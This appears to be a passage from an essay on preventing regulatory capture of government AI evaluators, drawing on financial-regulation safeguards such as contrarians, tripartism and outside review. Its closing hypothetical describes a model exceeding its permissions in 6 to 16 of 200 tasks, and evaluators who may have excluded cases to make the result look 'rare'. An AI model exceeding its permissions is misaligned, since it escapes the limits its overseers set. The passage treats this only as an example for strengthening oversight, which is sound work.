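Veltrop and de Haan would rather strengthen supervisors' identification with their own profession than limit their contact with bankers. They suggest introductory programmes, follow-up courses and a professional association. Their main evidence is that, in the survey, supervisors who identified more with finance performed worse only if their professional identity was weak. Nobody has tested whether a course can create the kind of identity the survey measured. Sunita Sah's work also suggests that people who are very sure of their professionalism may guard against influence less.

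The idea is attractive for AI because it would sacrifice almost no expertise. But AI evaluation is a new occupation, and many evaluators work for the companies. An association that admitted everyone who tests models would introduce government testers to more company staff and might leave them feeling closer to the industry. The association would need its own standards, such as a duty to disclose excluded results, and a way to discipline members who broke them.

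Higher pay and prestige would raise regulators' status relative to the industry's. An official who feels equal to the industry people she meets may find it easier to contradict them. CFA Institute recommends paying regulators as professionals whose work is complex, and Pagliari reports a similar proposal to raise the reputation of their agencies. Kwak adds that prosecuting bankers, where the facts justify it, could reduce the industry's prestige.

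Recruiting from several disciplines addresses shared identity because a team with mixed training has no single professional group to belong to. The IMF tried a mild version after complaints, quoted by Pagliari, that it had "less intellectual diversity than the Pentagon". It hired a few career staff who might approach policy questions differently. The IMF's evaluators still blamed groupthink for its failure to warn of the 2008 crisis, so those few hires were evidently not enough.

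A simple calculation suggests why outsiders can be valuable even if they know less. Suppose eight testers have such similar training that they all notice a given flaw or all miss it, and they miss 30 percent of flaws. Hiring a ninth person just like them changes nothing. Two outsiders who each miss 70 percent of flaws, independently of the others, would reduce the share that everybody misses to

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

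The team now overlooks about 15 percent of flaws, half as many as before. Real testers don't overlap this completely, and the outsiders have to persuade eight experts to listen to them. But the example is a reason to add people from other fields even when they would be poor replacements for the specialists.

### People whose job is to disagree

A tester who thinks her colleagues are being too lenient with a company may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Appointing someone to object makes disagreement part of that person's job, so it does less damage to their friendships. This safeguard addresses relationships within the team as well as with the company.

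McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011), in *Regulatory Contrarians*, define a regulatory contrarian more strictly than the usual devil's advocate. She has privileged access to the agency but is independent of it in budget, staff or priorities. Her task is to study the agency and the market and report on what is going wrong, and people pay attention because of her position. The paper identifies four kinds in financial regulation: ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers. It claims only that contrarians can "modestly" reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt.

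Segarra's career at the New York Fed suggests why independence matters. In his Senate testimony, Beim (2014) called her "contrarian and outspoken" and noted that she was soon dismissed. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a contrarian whose manager can fire her has to consider how much disagreement that manager will tolerate. As a partial remedy, the IMF's evaluators proposed letting staff publish some reports without the board's endorsement.

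An AI institute could appoint a contrarian without losing any of its specialists. She would need access to the same transcripts as the testers and the right to publish a dissent. If she came from the same laboratories as her colleagues, however, she might dispute details while still sharing all their main assumptions.

Tripartism, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991, goes further by bringing in a rival group. It would give a non-governmental organisation full access to the regulatory process and the legal standing to enforce the rules itself. Competition for this role should make these organisations harder to capture. Kwak also mentions negotiated rulemaking, in which rival groups work out a proposed rule together, and official public advocates who represent consumers before an agency. All three give officials regular contact with people outside the industry.

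Weaker versions have been tried in finance. The European Parliament sponsored Finance Watch, a coalition of consumer groups, trade unions and others, as a counterweight to industry lobbying. Britain's Financial Services Authority had a Consumer Panel before 2008 but still supervised the banks too lightly. This is a limited test of such panels, because they deal mostly with how firms treat customers and much less with whether a bank is about to fail. Christine Farnish, the authority's former director of consumer affairs, thinks internal panels need independent consumer bodies alongside them that can set their own agenda and criticise regulators in public.

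Full tripartism would not suit today's AI institutes, because they have no binding rules for an outside group to enforce and few companies would let several campaigning organisations inspect an unreleased model. An official advocate with security clearance is more realistic. The advocate should probably come from a consumer group, a union or a hospital, because many of the non-profits that know most about AI safety belong to the same networks as the testers.

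### Outside review and arguing against oneself

Outside reviewers can help with all three mechanisms if they have different loyalties, admire different people and don't know the company's staff. Kwak suggests the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules from many agencies, so its staff are less likely to identify with any one industry. He also suggests advisory boards of academics, who can check an agency's data and methods.

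Beim's review is evidence that an outsider can learn things an agency's managers don't hear. But PropertyCasualty360 reported that the New York Fed let him in on condition that the results stayed secret, so at first nobody outside could press it to act. Reviewers can also fail to change anything. Rajan criticised the Federal Reserve's assumptions directly to its officials in 2005, and its policy stayed the same. Academics may also have ties to the industry.

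In AI, a peer reviewer could easily be a former colleague of the people under review. Institutes in other countries might be better placed, as the OCC's foreign reviewers were when they questioned its practice of basing examiners inside banks. Review takes time and needs access to confidential material, but it doesn't require the institute to give up any staff.

The safeguard that requires the fewest resources is a form of debiasing, which means using a procedure to counteract a bias that people can't see in themselves. Kwak describes a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff, in which participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a legal dispute. Each side tended to judge the dispute in its own favour. When the experimenters made participants list the weaknesses in their own case, this bias disappeared and they settled more easily.

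The exercise affects how a person reaches a judgement, but doesn't change her identity, admiration or friendships. The parallel with regulators is imperfect because a supervisor, unlike a plaintiff, doesn't think she is on a side. An institute could address this by asking each tester to write the best case against whatever conclusion she has reached. This takes perhaps an hour, but it won't reveal an objection that nobody with her training would think of.

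### One team's next report

Imagine a government team of ten evaluators. Four came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. The other two are a statistician and a former hospital safety inspector. They have tested a new OpenAI model on 200 tasks, and they write in their draft that it exceeded its permissions six times, or 3 percent, which they call "rare". They left out ten more cases because the model seemed to have misunderstood its instructions. Including those would bring the total to 16, or 8 percent.

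The team may be right to exclude the ten cases, since people who have trained models are good at recognising when a model is confused. The team may also be making the excuse they would have made for their own model. The table shows what each safeguard would probably change.

| Safeguard | Change in the next report | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rule | Little, unless someone is hoping for a job at OpenAI | Old loyalties |
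| Arrival rule | The four from OpenAI step aside and six people decide | Four of the six trained at rival companies |
| Rotation | A new lead, with fewer contacts at OpenAI, checks the exclusions | The lead knows the model less well |
| Professional standards | The report has to disclose all exclusions | Testers may still call 8 percent "rare" |
| Mixed recruitment | The safety inspector asks why near misses don't count | Eight colleagues can outvote the two outsiders |
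| Contrarian | A published dissent gives the 8 percent figure | Readers may ignore it |
| Public advocate | The report considers who could be harmed | She relies on the team for technical facts |
| Outside review | Another institute classifies all 16 cases | Its staff may have similar backgrounds |
| Listing weaknesses | The authors admit that the result depends on the exclusions | They may not see other weaknesses |

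A stricter arrival rule excluding anyone from a leading developer would leave only the statistician and the safety inspector. They could write an independent report but might be unable to tell a confused model from a disobedient one.

The public advocate could make a large difference by asking whether a 3 percent rate should be called "rare". If people used the model for a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 breaches of its permissions daily.

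I think the team would gain most from listing weaknesses, publishing any dissent and sending the 16 cases to outsiders without naming the developer. Together these steps might delay the report by a few days, and all ten evaluators could keep working on it. If the outsiders also set aside the ten disputed cases, the original judgement was probably sound, whatever the team feels about OpenAI.
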